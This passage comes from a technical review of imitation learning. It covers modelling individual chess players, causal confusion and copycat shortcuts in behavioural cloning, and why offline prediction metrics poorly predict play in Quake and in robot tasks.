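The researchers tested Maia4All on 110 players who were not prototypes. With 20 games from each player, it reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Adjusting Maia-2 without the prototypes gave 51.9%. With 500 games, Maia4All reached only 53.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first 20 games. Tang and colleagues call the improvement comparable to that of the 2022 models, though Carlson puts the 2022 models' gain at four to five percentage points.

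Recognising a player is much easier than predicting their next move. From about 20 games, the matching network identified the right person among 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. The network had trained on other games by the same people, so the test measured recognition of known players.

Small preferences are enough to identify a player because they add up over many moves. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. With one of the two methods tried, the natural log of the probability given to a player's move was 0.020 higher on average under his own model than under the other players' models, a difference of 2% in probability per move. Over 800 moves, or about 20 games, the log differences add up to about 16, which makes the whole record roughly 13 million times more probable under the player's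 own model.

This also explains why personalising a model seldom changes the move it ranks first. Carlson learned a list of 32 numbers for each player to represent style. For players rated above 2500, the lists led the model to give the recorded moves slightly higher probability, but accuracy stayed at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is mainly a preference among reasonable moves. The lists improved predictions more for weak players than for strong ones. They helped most in the first five moves by each side, where people have favourite openings, but the usual test of move-matching accuracy leaves those moves out.

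### What move-matching accuracy misses

Move-matching accuracy compares one predicted move with one recorded move, but a person may respond differently to the same position on another day. Take the position in which the right move has a probability of 60% and four others have 10% each, and suppose that these are now one player's own habits. A program that always predicts the most common move scores 60%. A perfect copy of the player, which draws its moves with exactly the right probabilities, matches the recorded move in only

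0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%

of cases. The player would do no better if asked to repeat the game. The measure therefore rewards a program for never varying, even though the variation is part of what it should imitate.

Cross-entropy does not have this fault, because it is lowest when the learned probabilities equal the player's. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty. On Tang and colleagues' 110 players, Maia and Maia-2 had almost the same accuracy, at 51.3% and 51.5%, but Maia-2 was much better at estimating how likely the recorded moves were, lowering perplexity from 5.5 to 4.5.

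Neither measure tests whether a complete set of moves resembles a player's. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tried to test this for 16 leading twentieth-century players, such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They converted the boards before and after each move into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often a player's and a model's moves landed in each cell. The distance between the two is 0 if these frequencies are identical and at most 1.

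| | Move-matching accuracy | Average distance from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adjusted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own held-out games | | 0.046 |

With search, the model matched far fewer moves but came closer to the player's overall pattern. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of style, but they warn that search and the compression into a map may only have smoothed out differences. The result also calls for caution because the measure pools all positions, which makes it lenient in the same way as the pooled test in River Raid. Even the best model was typically about as far from its player as the two most similar players in the study were from each other (0.101).

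Hanna tested models in complete games. The eight players had met one another in 1,609 recorded games, which Hanna excluded from training. Each of the 28 pairs of models then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared these games with the real ones using total variation distance, which is half the summed difference used for River Raid and so runs from 0 to 1.

One method replaced the usual list of numbers representing a rating with a separate list for each player. This mainly brought the simulated results closer to the real ones, and the distance between their frequencies of wins, draws and losses fell from 0.164 to 0.150. The other method adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves. It had no effect on the results and mainly improved the openings, where the distance between simulated and real play fell from 0.555 to 0.437.

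With at most 131 real games per pair, chance alone would produce a distance of more than 0.3 for openings. Chance added less to the distance for the personal models, which may account for part of their improvement. Better evidence that they learned something about each individual comes from Hanna's test of all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, in which the correct assignment matched the real openings best. The results are harder to interpret because the program used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely, and the models could neither resign nor agree to a draw.

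### A predicted blunder and the player's aim

Chess has an official goal, so a program can grade a move without asking the player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimate that chance from Stockfish's evaluation of the position and the results of past games from positions with similar evaluations. They trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. Given the position, Stockfish's evaluation, the players' ratings and the time left, the network was right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders.

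Such predictions can be useful for teaching. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move, and the Maia networks predict that players stop choosing it at a rating of around 1500. The researchers suggest that a player who keeps making predictable mistakes like this one can tell what to work on, which is not possible with random mistakes.

But predicting a mistake does not explain it. Suppose a player moves the queen to a square where a bishop can take it. The player may have overlooked the bishop, may have hoped that taking the queen would leave the opponent open to checkmate, or may have been trying a risky idea in a game whose result didn't matter. The log records the same position and move in each case, and a network trained on many such games learns only how often the move occurs. A program that assumed every move served the player's goals would have to conclude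 that this player wanted to lose the queen. A later section on inferring goals discusses this problem.

Carlson ran into a related problem when sorting moves into types. A program could label checks, forks and castling, but not sacrifices, in which a player deliberately gives up a piece for some other advantage. Whether the piece is really lost depends on how far ahead one looks, and whether the advantage is worth it is a matter of judgement. Later moves sometimes indicate what the player intended. If the opponent takes an exposed queen and the player immediately gives checkmate, the player probably left it there deliberately. But if the opponent doesn't take the queen, the log may never show whether it was a trap or an oversight.

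## Brake lights and past key presses: copying from the wrong cue

Maia predicted chess moves better when it also received the players' last few moves. In a game that runs in real time, similar information can improve a clone's predictions but ruin its play. A network that learns to predict actions can use any input that accompanies them, whether or not the player acted because of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings.

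Two networks learn to imitate a driver from recordings. The first receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first can do so by braking whenever the light is on, because a driver who brakes usually keeps braking for many frames. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so a network that relies on the light has no cue to start braking when a pedestrian steps out. The second network has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well.

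In the notation of causal inference, the first network has learned P(brake | light on), which is close to 1 in the recordings. It needed to learn P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver brakes if someone switches the light on by hand, which is no higher than usual. Covering the dashboard helps because it stops the network from fitting the recordings by relying on the light, a method that fails in play.

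De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks, using programs as the demonstrators. In three Atari games, they drew a small number on the screen that showed the previous action. They trained clones with and without the number, using the same architecture and demonstrations, and both predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the clone trained with the number had the lower prediction error but earned less reward. Across the five tasks, clones with the extra cue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did.

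They also cite an experiment in Grand Theft Auto V in which nobody had added a misleading cue on purpose. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it went about half as far as the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

### Finding the real cause

It may be impossible to tell from recordings alone which inputs matter. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the misleading input carried 0.65 bits of information about the next action, and the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. A standard check tests whether an input still carries information about the next action once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs dropped below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action already determine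 the car's position and speed. Anyone relying on this check would wrongly conclude that none of the inputs was a cause.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used experiments to look for the causes of the player's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a network for each, so they trained a single network. For each training example, they hid a random selection of inputs and gave the network a list of the hidden ones. The trained network could then play with any selection of inputs hidden.

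One way to choose among the selections of inputs is to let the network play using different ones, record the total reward, and estimate how much each input contributes to it. Another is to find situations where the selections lead to different actions and ask the demonstrator what to do. If a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off, a version that relies on the light will keep driving, while one that relies on the view of the road will brake, so one answer from the demonstrator is enough to choose between them.

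Testing different selections of inputs in play found the right ones within tens of episodes in Mountain Car and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the demonstrator also helped in Mountain Car and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but was ineffective in the Atari games. Testing in play worked there, but it needs a reward, which cloning was supposed to make unnecessary. It also needs separate inputs, so another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 values. If one of those values combines the ball with the misleading cue, hiding that value removes both.

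### Repeating the last action

In most video games, the player's previous action is a misleading cue of this kind, because people hold keys down for many frames. If a player changes keys once a second in a recording with 20 frames per second, a policy that repeats the last action is right 95% of the time. It is wrong only on the frames where the player responded to something new. In play, such a policy would never change its action, so if it started at rest it would stay at rest.

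Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Leaving past actions out of the input may not prevent it, because a network can often infer the last action from the movement between two frames. To detect copying, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. The clone's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's in all six simulated robot tasks they tested. In Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Some clones trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

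Their remedy divides the policy in two. An encoder summarises the recent observations as a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the list, and the encoder is rewarded for making this difficult. Hiding everything about the previous action would also hide much of the current one, since they are usually alike, so the adversary also receives the correct current action. The encoder is then rewarded for hiding the previous action only when the player has just switched keys, because otherwise the adversary can infer it from the current action. A further penalty limits the total information in the list.

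The table shows the average rewards in four of the six tasks. Both clones received two consecutive observations.

| Task | Plain clone | Clone with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

In Hopper, using the adversary without the further penalty raised the error in predicting recorded actions more than tenfold, yet more than doubled the reward. Choosing between policies by their offline prediction error would therefore have favoured the worse player. However, the policies in these tasks received the robots' joint positions directly, whereas in most games a policy receives images. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not yet significant with images.

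Removing one cue can also make a network rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, a policy that was not given the last speed command relied on the measured speed instead.

### Giving the past actions back

Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, encountered the copycat problem while training one network to play many 3D games. The network did well on offline metrics but played poorly until they removed the past actions from its input. Removing them caused a problem in the racing game Need for Speed, where players may shift into gear at any point during the countdown. The longer players have waited, the more likely they are to shift on the next frame, and the network cannot learn this pattern if its input does not show whether it has already shifted. The team expected to restore the past actions once it had larger networks and more data.

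It did so in January 2026 with Pixels2Play, the model trained on the 8,300 hours of human play described earlier. The recordings cover more than 40 games, including Doom, Fortnite and several Roblox games. Yue and colleagues trained versions with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Each version receives the frames and actions from the last 200 steps, or ten seconds. During training, these are the human's actions, and the network cannot see the action it has to predict. With past actions as input, the policy held keys for several frames before switching, which looked more human. Copying was still pronounced when the team had little data, or when the main network predicted the keys directly instead of through a small separate decoder.

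More data also improved the predictions in a regular way. For the largest model, the lowest test loss L after training on D frames followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

The first term is the estimated limit of the loss with unlimited data. Each doubling of the data reduces the rest by about 15%, so halving the rest takes roughly 19 times as much data. The loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, where 1 means complete certainty. A limit so close to 1 is plausible for a network that is given the keys that were down a twentieth of a second ago, but it makes the loss a poor measure of whether the network has also learned to interpret the screen.

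### A toy braking task

Yue and colleagues built a task with a known right answer so they could study causes directly. The observation contains one bit for whether an obstacle is present, one for whether the brake was on in the previous step (the brake light), and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. If obstacles and the gaps between them each last 20 frames, the brake light agrees with the correct action in 38 of every 40 frames. A learner can tell that the light is the wrong cue only from the first frame of each obstacle and the first frame after it.

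The researchers measured how well a network had learned the difference with

c = ln P(brake | obstacle, light off) − ln P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

If the network brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle alone and 0.1 for the light alone, c is about 2.2. If the probabilities are swapped, c is about −2.2. A perfect policy never brakes for the light alone, so its c is infinite.

A linear network, which adds up weighted inputs, can represent the right rule by giving all the weight to the obstacle. But in the experiment, a linear network with random starting weights made no progress towards that rule. Networks with extra layers and a nonlinear step between layers all came close to it, and deeper ones did so faster.

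The linear network's failure is puzzling. If it was trained on cross-entropy, as is usual for such a choice, its loss has no false minimum to get stuck in. The loss can approach zero only if the network also gets the two telling frames right, so training with small enough steps should eventually raise c. The failure probably reflects the length or settings of the training runs, so it is weak evidence that linear networks cannot learn causes. The finding that depth speeds up learning does not depend on this result.

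### Swapping the frames

Nobody can list the true causes of each action in a real game, so Yue and colleagues used a rougher measure for the large models. They took recorded sequences and replaced each frame, with a probability of one half, by a frame from another scene in the same game. The action history stayed the same. They then compared the model's predictions before and after the swap at ten points in each sequence and added up the differences:

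score = Σ KL( f(frames, actions) ‖ f(swapped frames, actions) )

Here f is the model's set of probabilities for the next action, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a model gives "forward" a probability of 0.9. If it is only copying the last key, the swap changes nothing and contributes 0. If the swap lowers the probability to 0.5, with the rest going to one other action, it contributes 0.37.

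The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues conclude that scaling up both may be a practical way to reduce causal confusion. The result is good evidence that larger models trained on more data depend less on the action history alone, but it does not establish whether they depend on the right part of the screen.

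Because the brake light is on the screen, a policy that brakes only when it sees the light would change its predictions after a swap and get a high score. So would the Pong clone that read its last action from the number in the corner. Even a policy that infers its last key press from the movement between frames, as in the copycat problem, would change its predictions a lot when half the frames are swapped for others.

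The score also depends on how confident the model is at the start. If a model starts at 0.99 instead of 0.9 and also drops to 0.5, its contribution is 0.64 instead of 0.37, although both models have become equally uncertain. This may be part of why the score kept rising even after a model had begun to overfit, fitting its training data more closely while predicting other recordings less well. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on only 30 million frames scored higher than one trained on 500 million frames. Yue and colleagues therefore compared models at their lowest test loss and advise reading the two measures together.

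The comparison of large models is also not a repeat of the toy experiment on depth, because the models' size and depth did not increase together. The table adds their results in two small test games, a hovercraft race and a shooter, with the average and standard deviation of 16 runs.

| Parameters | Layers | Lap time (seconds) | Hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |
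| 300 million | 20 | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 |
| 600 million | 9 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |

The 600-million-parameter model did slightly better in both games than the 300-million-parameter model, with fewer than half as many layers but each twice as wide. The differences in the shooter are small compared with the variation between runs. People who watched videos of four commercial games without knowing which model was playing showed a clearer preference for the larger models. This supports the claim that scale improves play, but play can improve for many reasons other than less copying.

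Another difficulty is that the score uses recordings of people who were playing well. *MOON* (2026) tested how four policies that followed written directions through simulated buildings used their history of past frames after going off route. Erasing that history lowered their success rate from 76% to 48% when they were on the right route, but raised it from 14% to 29% when they had just strayed. At that point, a program that knew the shortest path nearly always turned, while the policies carried on without turning in 48% of cases with their history and 11% without it.

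The researchers also replaced the history with frames from a different scene. On the right route this lowered success, so the policies were using what the frames contained. Ten or more steps after a mistake, the replacement made almost no difference, and nearly all the harm from keeping a history remained. A policy can therefore be sensitive to past frames on the recorded route but not after it strays, which a score computed on human recordings would not show.

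### A dispute over the diagnosis

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that clones come to rely on their own past actions but reject the causal explanation. A confounder, in the strict sense, is a hidden factor that influences both the cue and the action, and nothing was hidden in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because the network received everything the demonstrator used. With unlimited data covering every combination of obstacle and brake light, plain cloning would learn the right rule. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data, or networks that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. They describe the failure as covariate shift made worse by feedback. A clone brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

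Spencer and colleagues repeated some of the standard tests with more thorough training and different networks. Adding the previous action as an input changed little in five of seven tasks, including Mountain Car. In two simulated walking tasks it lowered the average reward by 13% and 17%, well within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the extra input is not harmful in itself. But the demonstrators were again programs that a network can copy almost exactly, and Spencer and colleagues consider these tests too easy to show the errors that matter in practice.

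The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is covariate shift, a program can run the policy in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and give more weight to recordings of those situations, without asking the player anything. Spencer and colleagues proved that this can prevent errors from compounding, provided the player visited every situation that the policy reaches.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found strong support for the view that the recordings cover too little. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. They added a training penalty that forced the network to work out this number. Its counting became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to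 count only in histories that looked like the demonstrator's, and the robot's own histories looked different. The researchers got better results by giving the policy only a few key moments, such as the frames in which a button was pressed, because two histories can then look the same even if their hesitations all differ.

This diagnosis also fits the Pixels2Play results, because a problem caused by limited data should shrink as data grows. But human players often act on something the network does not receive, and Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden cause can make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a player hears footsteps behind a door and stands still to listen. The clone receives no sound, but in the recordings a player who was standing still a moment ago has often heard something, so standing still is a good prediction for the next frame. The network makes the same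 prediction after the clone's own pauses, although those are not evidence of footsteps, and more recordings would only make that prediction more confident.

Giving some situations more weight in training does not solve this. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that methods for covariate shift change which situations count most in the training error but keep the recorded relationship between the imitator's observations and the expert's action. In the footsteps example, that relationship misleads the clone.

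### A shortcut that more data does not remove

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that persists however much data there is, even though nothing is hidden. They wanted to improve a large robot model without retraining it. A person takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and a small network learns a correction to add to the large model's action. If the large model chooses b and the person chooses h, the correct label is h − b. Showing the small network b seems natural, since b is the action it has to correct.

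With x for the camera images and the robot's position, and Δ for the correction, the small network's error is

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to predict the person's whole action, so for any set of recordings, learning the correction is the same problem as learning to act from scratch. The small network can cancel the large model's action b exactly by copying it with the sign reversed, but it still has to work out the person's action h from the images. If the large model moves the gripper 10 millimetres where 12 are needed, and 30 where 32 are needed, the useful correction is to add 2 millimetres each time, but a network that cancels b has to learn the full distances of 12 and 32 instead.

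In a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. With a small network that received b, success fell to 40%, and the gripper often hovered over the target, making small movements until time ran out. When the small network did not receive b but still received the size of the large model's intended movement, success rose to 95%. These averages come from few trials, but the difference is large.

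Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and say that no amount of data removes it. They prove that the shortcut always remains an exact solution, but not that it always does harm. With enough corrections in enough situations, a network that learned h from scratch would also act correctly. It fails here because it is small and has only a few hours of human corrections, collected in situations where the large model had already failed.

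## Quake: accurate imitation that does not finish the level

Quake, a first-person shooter from 1996, is a good test of whether accurate predictions lead to good play, because the game registers when a player reaches the exit. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained a small policy on the Quake recordings that Yue and colleagues released with Pixels2Play. The policy got through the opening of the first level every time but never reached the exit.

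### A small policy for one game

Malyshau worked alone, with help from AI coding tools, and used 6,849 recordings, totaling about 475 hours. The policy builds on DINOv3, an image network from Meta that converts each frame into lists of numbers, one for the whole frame and one for each of 1,000 small patches. Malyshau left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a network with 11 million parameters, which turns some of these lists into key presses and mouse movements. This network receives the whole-frame list and the lists for 40 evenly spaced patches from each of four frames, which together span 300 milliseconds.

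Ten times a second, the policy gives a separate probability for each of 33 keys and three mouse buttons, and predicts the mouse movement as two numbers. It has no map, goal or record of its previous actions. Running DINOv3 over all the recordings takes an estimated 23 hours on one graphics card, but training the small network took 3.3 minutes and used about 3% of the available four-frame sequences.

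The design shares two weaknesses with earlier projects. It draws each key independently, which allows combinations that no player would use, and it predicts mouse movement as a number, which can lead to mode averaging.

### Forty attempts at the first level

The route to the exit leads through automatic doors to a room with a button, down past a gate, over a bridge and then to a lift. Malyshau numbered 15 landmarks from 0 at the start to 14 at the exit, and scored each episode by the highest-numbered landmark the policy came near. An episode lasted up to two minutes of game time. The game paused while the policy computed, so slow hardware could not affect the result.

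| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Reached the doors, the button room and the descent past the gate | 20 | 20 |
| Scored at least one kill | 19 | 19 |
| Median landmark | 5 | 6 |
| Highest landmark | 9 | 7 |
| Died | 15 | 18 |
| Finished the level | 0 | 0 |

The descent past the gate is landmark 4. Of the 40 episodes, 28 got beyond it, 21 reached at least the near end of the bridge, 8 reached at least the far end, and only one got as far as the lift. If the policy passed each of the ten landmarks after the descent 70% of the time, as it did the first, it would finish the level in about 3% of episodes (0.7^10). It did worse than that at the later landmarks. All 40 episodes failed to finish, which makes a completion rate above about 9% unlikely but does not prove that the policy can never finish.

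The policy never stood still for more than 3.9 seconds, but it often got stuck facing a wall or water at close range. The human recordings included similar views, and the players did not always turn the same way to get out of them. Malyshau considers this consistent with both covariate shift and ambiguous demonstrations, but not proof of either.

Something besides dying also kept the policy from finishing the level. When Malyshau sharpened the policy's vision by giving it all 1,000 patches instead of 40, deaths over 40 episodes fell from 33 to 17 and kills rose from 60 to 77. But the average landmark reached fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.2, and only 35 episodes reached the descent.

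### Why better predictions did not improve play

Malyshau also tried training for longer, using more sequences, and showing the policy a longer history. All three raised its F1 score on held-out recordings. This score is high when the policy predicts most of the keys the player held down and few that the player did not. The table compares F1 scores with the landmarks reached in four episodes. Where Malyshau tested several saved versions of a policy, the table gives the one that got furthest.

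| Change | F1 score | Landmarks reached | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 6, 4, 4, 7 | 5.25 |
| Four passes over the same sequences | 0.600 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 4.5 |
| Four times as many sequences | 0.598 | 4, 5, 4, 2 | 3.75 |
| Eight frames instead of four | 0.597 | 2, 4, 4, 7 | 4.25 |

These tests are too small to show that the changes made play worse. In the first batch of 20 episodes, the landmark typically varied by about 1.4 between episodes, so an average over four episodes is uncertain by about 0.7. Malyshau concludes only that the offline metrics were unreliable for choosing between versions of this policy.

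A plausible reason is covariate shift. Extra training can slightly improve the predictions for ordinary running, turning and shooting, but the score hardly depends on what the policy would do after it misses a doorway and ends up in a corner.

Cowling (2026) measured the gap on a larger scale in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, using the robot arm that puts a ball in a basket. The study compared the offline errors of 82 trained policies with their results in 930 attempts. Within each type of policy, a lower error went with more successes, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Across types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The type with the lowest error usually failed to start moving and succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

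Held-out recordings cannot show that a policy will never move the arm, because the person operating it always moved it eventually. A policy that holds still even scores well on the idle frames at the start, where holding still is the correct prediction. The reversal is partly because Cowling scored some types of policy over longer sequences of actions than others, and errors grow with length. In attempts where the arm did move, offline error still predicted success well for one type of policy.

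Yue and colleagues found a similar gap in games. They trained a 600-million-parameter model first on many public gameplay videos, then on their own recordings. Another network guessed the key presses for the videos. The resulting model predicted held-out actions substantially better than a same-sized model trained only on the recordings, but people who watched both play did not significantly prefer it. The researchers suspect that the videos taught it movements that look out of place in a particular game.

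### Past actions and practice at recovery

In a further test, Malyshau gave the Quake policy a simple form of memory, the keys it had held in the previous step. The program hid these keys in half of the training examples to discourage the policy from copying them. Over 20 episodes, the median landmark rose from 5 to 5.5, but the number of episodes with a kill fell from 19 to 17 and the number ending in death rose from 15 to 16, so the memory made no clear difference. Malyshau notes that this does not contradict the success of Pixels2Play with past actions, since that model had a different design and also trained on human corrections.

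In another test, the policy trained more often on recorded sequences that began with views like those in which it had failed. This method resembles the reweighting that Spencer and colleagues proposed. Deaths in 20 episodes fell from 15 to 10, and the median landmark rose from 5 to 6. But only 18 episodes reached the descent, only 16 included a kill, and the policy developed a habit of sprinting down corridors. Although reweighting can change how a policy behaves, it cannot teach the policy a way out of a corner if no player demonstrated one.

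### Three buttons and a door

Yue and colleagues tested Pixels2Play in a part of Quake where three red buttons along a maze open a door. According to their project page, the model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without instructions, and in about 80% when someone typed "press the red button".

The recordings give only weak evidence that the buttons matter. Many players pressed them while turning round, so a run in which the player presses a button looks much like one in which the player narrowly misses it. The training loss makes this worse because it weights every frame equally.

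Suppose that each button depends on a single decision, which the policy gets right with probability p. It then opens the door with probability p³, which is about 20% for p = 0.58 and 80% for p = 0.93. Raising p from 0.58 to 0.93 lowers the total logarithmic penalty for the three decisions by

3 × (ln 0.93 − ln 0.58) ≈ 1.4

At 20 frames per second, a one-minute run has 1,200 frames, so the average penalty per frame falls by only about 0.0012. A policy that opens the door a quarter as often could still have the better offline score if it predicts ordinary running slightly better.

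One response is to score the policy only at the decisive moments. Cowling cites robotics research in which this made offline error a better predictor of success. But someone has to identify those moments, because they aren't marked in the recording.

The evidence that text helps is fairly good, though the researchers ran each model only five times with the instruction and five times without. If 20% and 80% mean one and four runs out of five, chance would produce a difference at least that large in favour of text about 10% of the time. But success rose in all four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

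An earlier version gave more mixed results. In *Learning to play*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025) started it five times from the same point in Doom. It picked up a nearby shotgun once without instructions and every time when told to. It reached a door marked with a red cross once without instructions and only twice when told to. In Quake, telling it to press a button that extends a bridge raised its successes from none to two out of five. An instruction can therefore influence what the policy attempts without ensuring success.

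### Writing the instructions afterwards

The policy learned to follow text instructions by training on ones that a vision-language model had written for the recordings. Commercial vision-language models typically process about one frame a second, which is too few to time an instruction like "turn left" accurately. Yue and colleagues therefore asked the model for goals that last longer than a single turn. The model also had to give each instruction a start and end time, leave out repetitive events such as individual shots, and normally space the instructions at least eight seconds apart.

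The request also specified which events mattered in each kind of game. For shooters, it listed keys, weapons, route choices and pressing a wall switch to open a door. The researchers therefore supplied part of the knowledge that buttons are important, and the person who typed the instruction in the maze test supplied it again.

During training, the policy receives the text as well as the frames. Without the text, it learns what players did on average at a certain spot, including those who were busy with an enemy or had already pressed the switch. With "press the switch" as input, it learns mainly from players who went on to press one. This makes the right action much more likely, but the researchers report that the model can follow only simple instructions similar to those in training.

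The vision-language model infers intentions from behaviour, so its instructions tend to fit whatever happened. It may write "press the button" when a player backs into a button while fleeing from a monster, or describe a walk along the corridor when a player searches for the button and misses it. Such instructions do little harm when the aim is to connect words with outcomes, but they are a poor record of what players wanted. Players stated their goal in advance for a small share of the recordings, and only a statement like that can identify a failed attempt.

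### Taking over when the policy is stuck

Pixels2Play also learned from correction data, the sessions in which an annotator took over when the policy got stuck. Training excludes the policy's own actions in these sessions so that the policy doesn't learn to repeat the mistakes that got it stuck.

Higashi and Song (2017) point out in *Active Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that taking over is easier for people than labelling actions for DAgger, because steering is hard to judge without feeling its effect. They tried the takeover method in the racing game Mario Kart 64, with a network that controlled only the steering. On an easy track, the network got stuck 12 times after training on a person's clean driving, 4 times after one round of corrections, and not at all after two. Its time fell from 4:13 to 2:36 over seven rounds, close to the human's 2:29.

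On a harder track with sharp turns and moving obstacles, the first version could not get past the opening turn. After seven rounds it completed the course in 4:23, but still needed three rescues; the human took 3:04. These results are encouraging, but each round also added data, and the students did not test whether the same amount of ordinary driving would have helped as much.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, made that comparison on eight robot tasks, two of them simulated. The original policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 complete demonstrations raised this by 32.7 percentage points, while adding 100 attempts with human takeovers, collected over four rounds, raised it by 68.3. In one simulated task, the extra demonstrations made the policy worse. *AutoIntervene* (2026) also found that targeted takeovers helped more than additional full demonstrations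 on seven robot tasks. It warns against takeovers that last too long, because the extra frames show situations the policy can already handle.

Ai and colleagues also used their two simulated tasks to test the effect of leaving the policy's own actions out of training. When they trained only on the demonstrations and the corrections, the robot succeeded in 92.8% of attempts at moving strawberries and 90.0% of attempts at fetching a radio from a fridge. When they also trained it to copy the policy's own actions, success fell to 10.8% on the strawberry task but only to 88.0% on the radio task.

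These studies make it likely that corrections helped Pixels2Play, but Yue and colleagues did not train a version without them. Corrections were a tiny part of their data, so the effect could be large for so little data or too small to notice. Malyshau names correction data as the most promising next step for Cortex. A person would take over at walls, in corners, in water and after fights.

### Human judges and the Cortex test

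In the blind video tests by Yue and colleagues, each model played Doom and Quake, starting three times from each of three points in each game. Each run lasted one to two minutes or until the model reached the next point. The judges counted visible faults, such as hitting walls, missing targets, standing idle and moving in a way no person would. The table shows the average number of faults in each model's nine Quake videos.

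| Parameters | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 7.1 |
| 300 million | 7.7 |
| 600 million | 4.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.6 |

Malyshau tested the smallest of these models on the same level as Cortex, in five episodes of two minutes each. It never finished the level, its median landmark was 1, and it never reached the descent that Cortex reached every time. Its longest motionless period in each episode lasted between 7 and 35 seconds, although the human judges had counted no idle periods in its nine Quake videos.

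The different starting points may explain part of this contrast. When Malyshau started both policies from a saved position past the descent, the 150-million-parameter model reached landmarks 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and Cortex reached 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The larger model may therefore struggle mainly in the opening, which a video that starts later would not show. The two tests also measure different things, since a policy that moves smoothly down the wrong corridor can have few visible faults and still make no progress.

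Malyshau warns against concluding from the comparison that small specialised policies are better. Cortex learned only Quake, while Pixels2Play learned many games, and the two differ in image resolution, memory, mouse sensitivity and decisions per second. Malyshau had also experimented repeatedly with Cortex on this level before choosing the final version. Five failures are compatible with a completion rate of up to 43%. NitroGen, another general model, did no better in the same test, but it was built for gamepads, and Malyshau had improvised the conversion to keyboard and mouse. Results on two other Quake levels were mixed.

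*Pixels2Play V0.3*, a blog post by Player2, the company behind the model, describes a video of an earlier version completing this level with two human interventions of about three seconds each. In another video, it completed the first level of Doom with two interventions of about a second each, both to trigger switches. Each result is a single recording, so neither gives a success rate. Malyshau's test allowed no help, so the same Quake run could have counted as a failure there without those roughly six seconds of intervention.

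## Minecraft: learning from videos that do not state a goal

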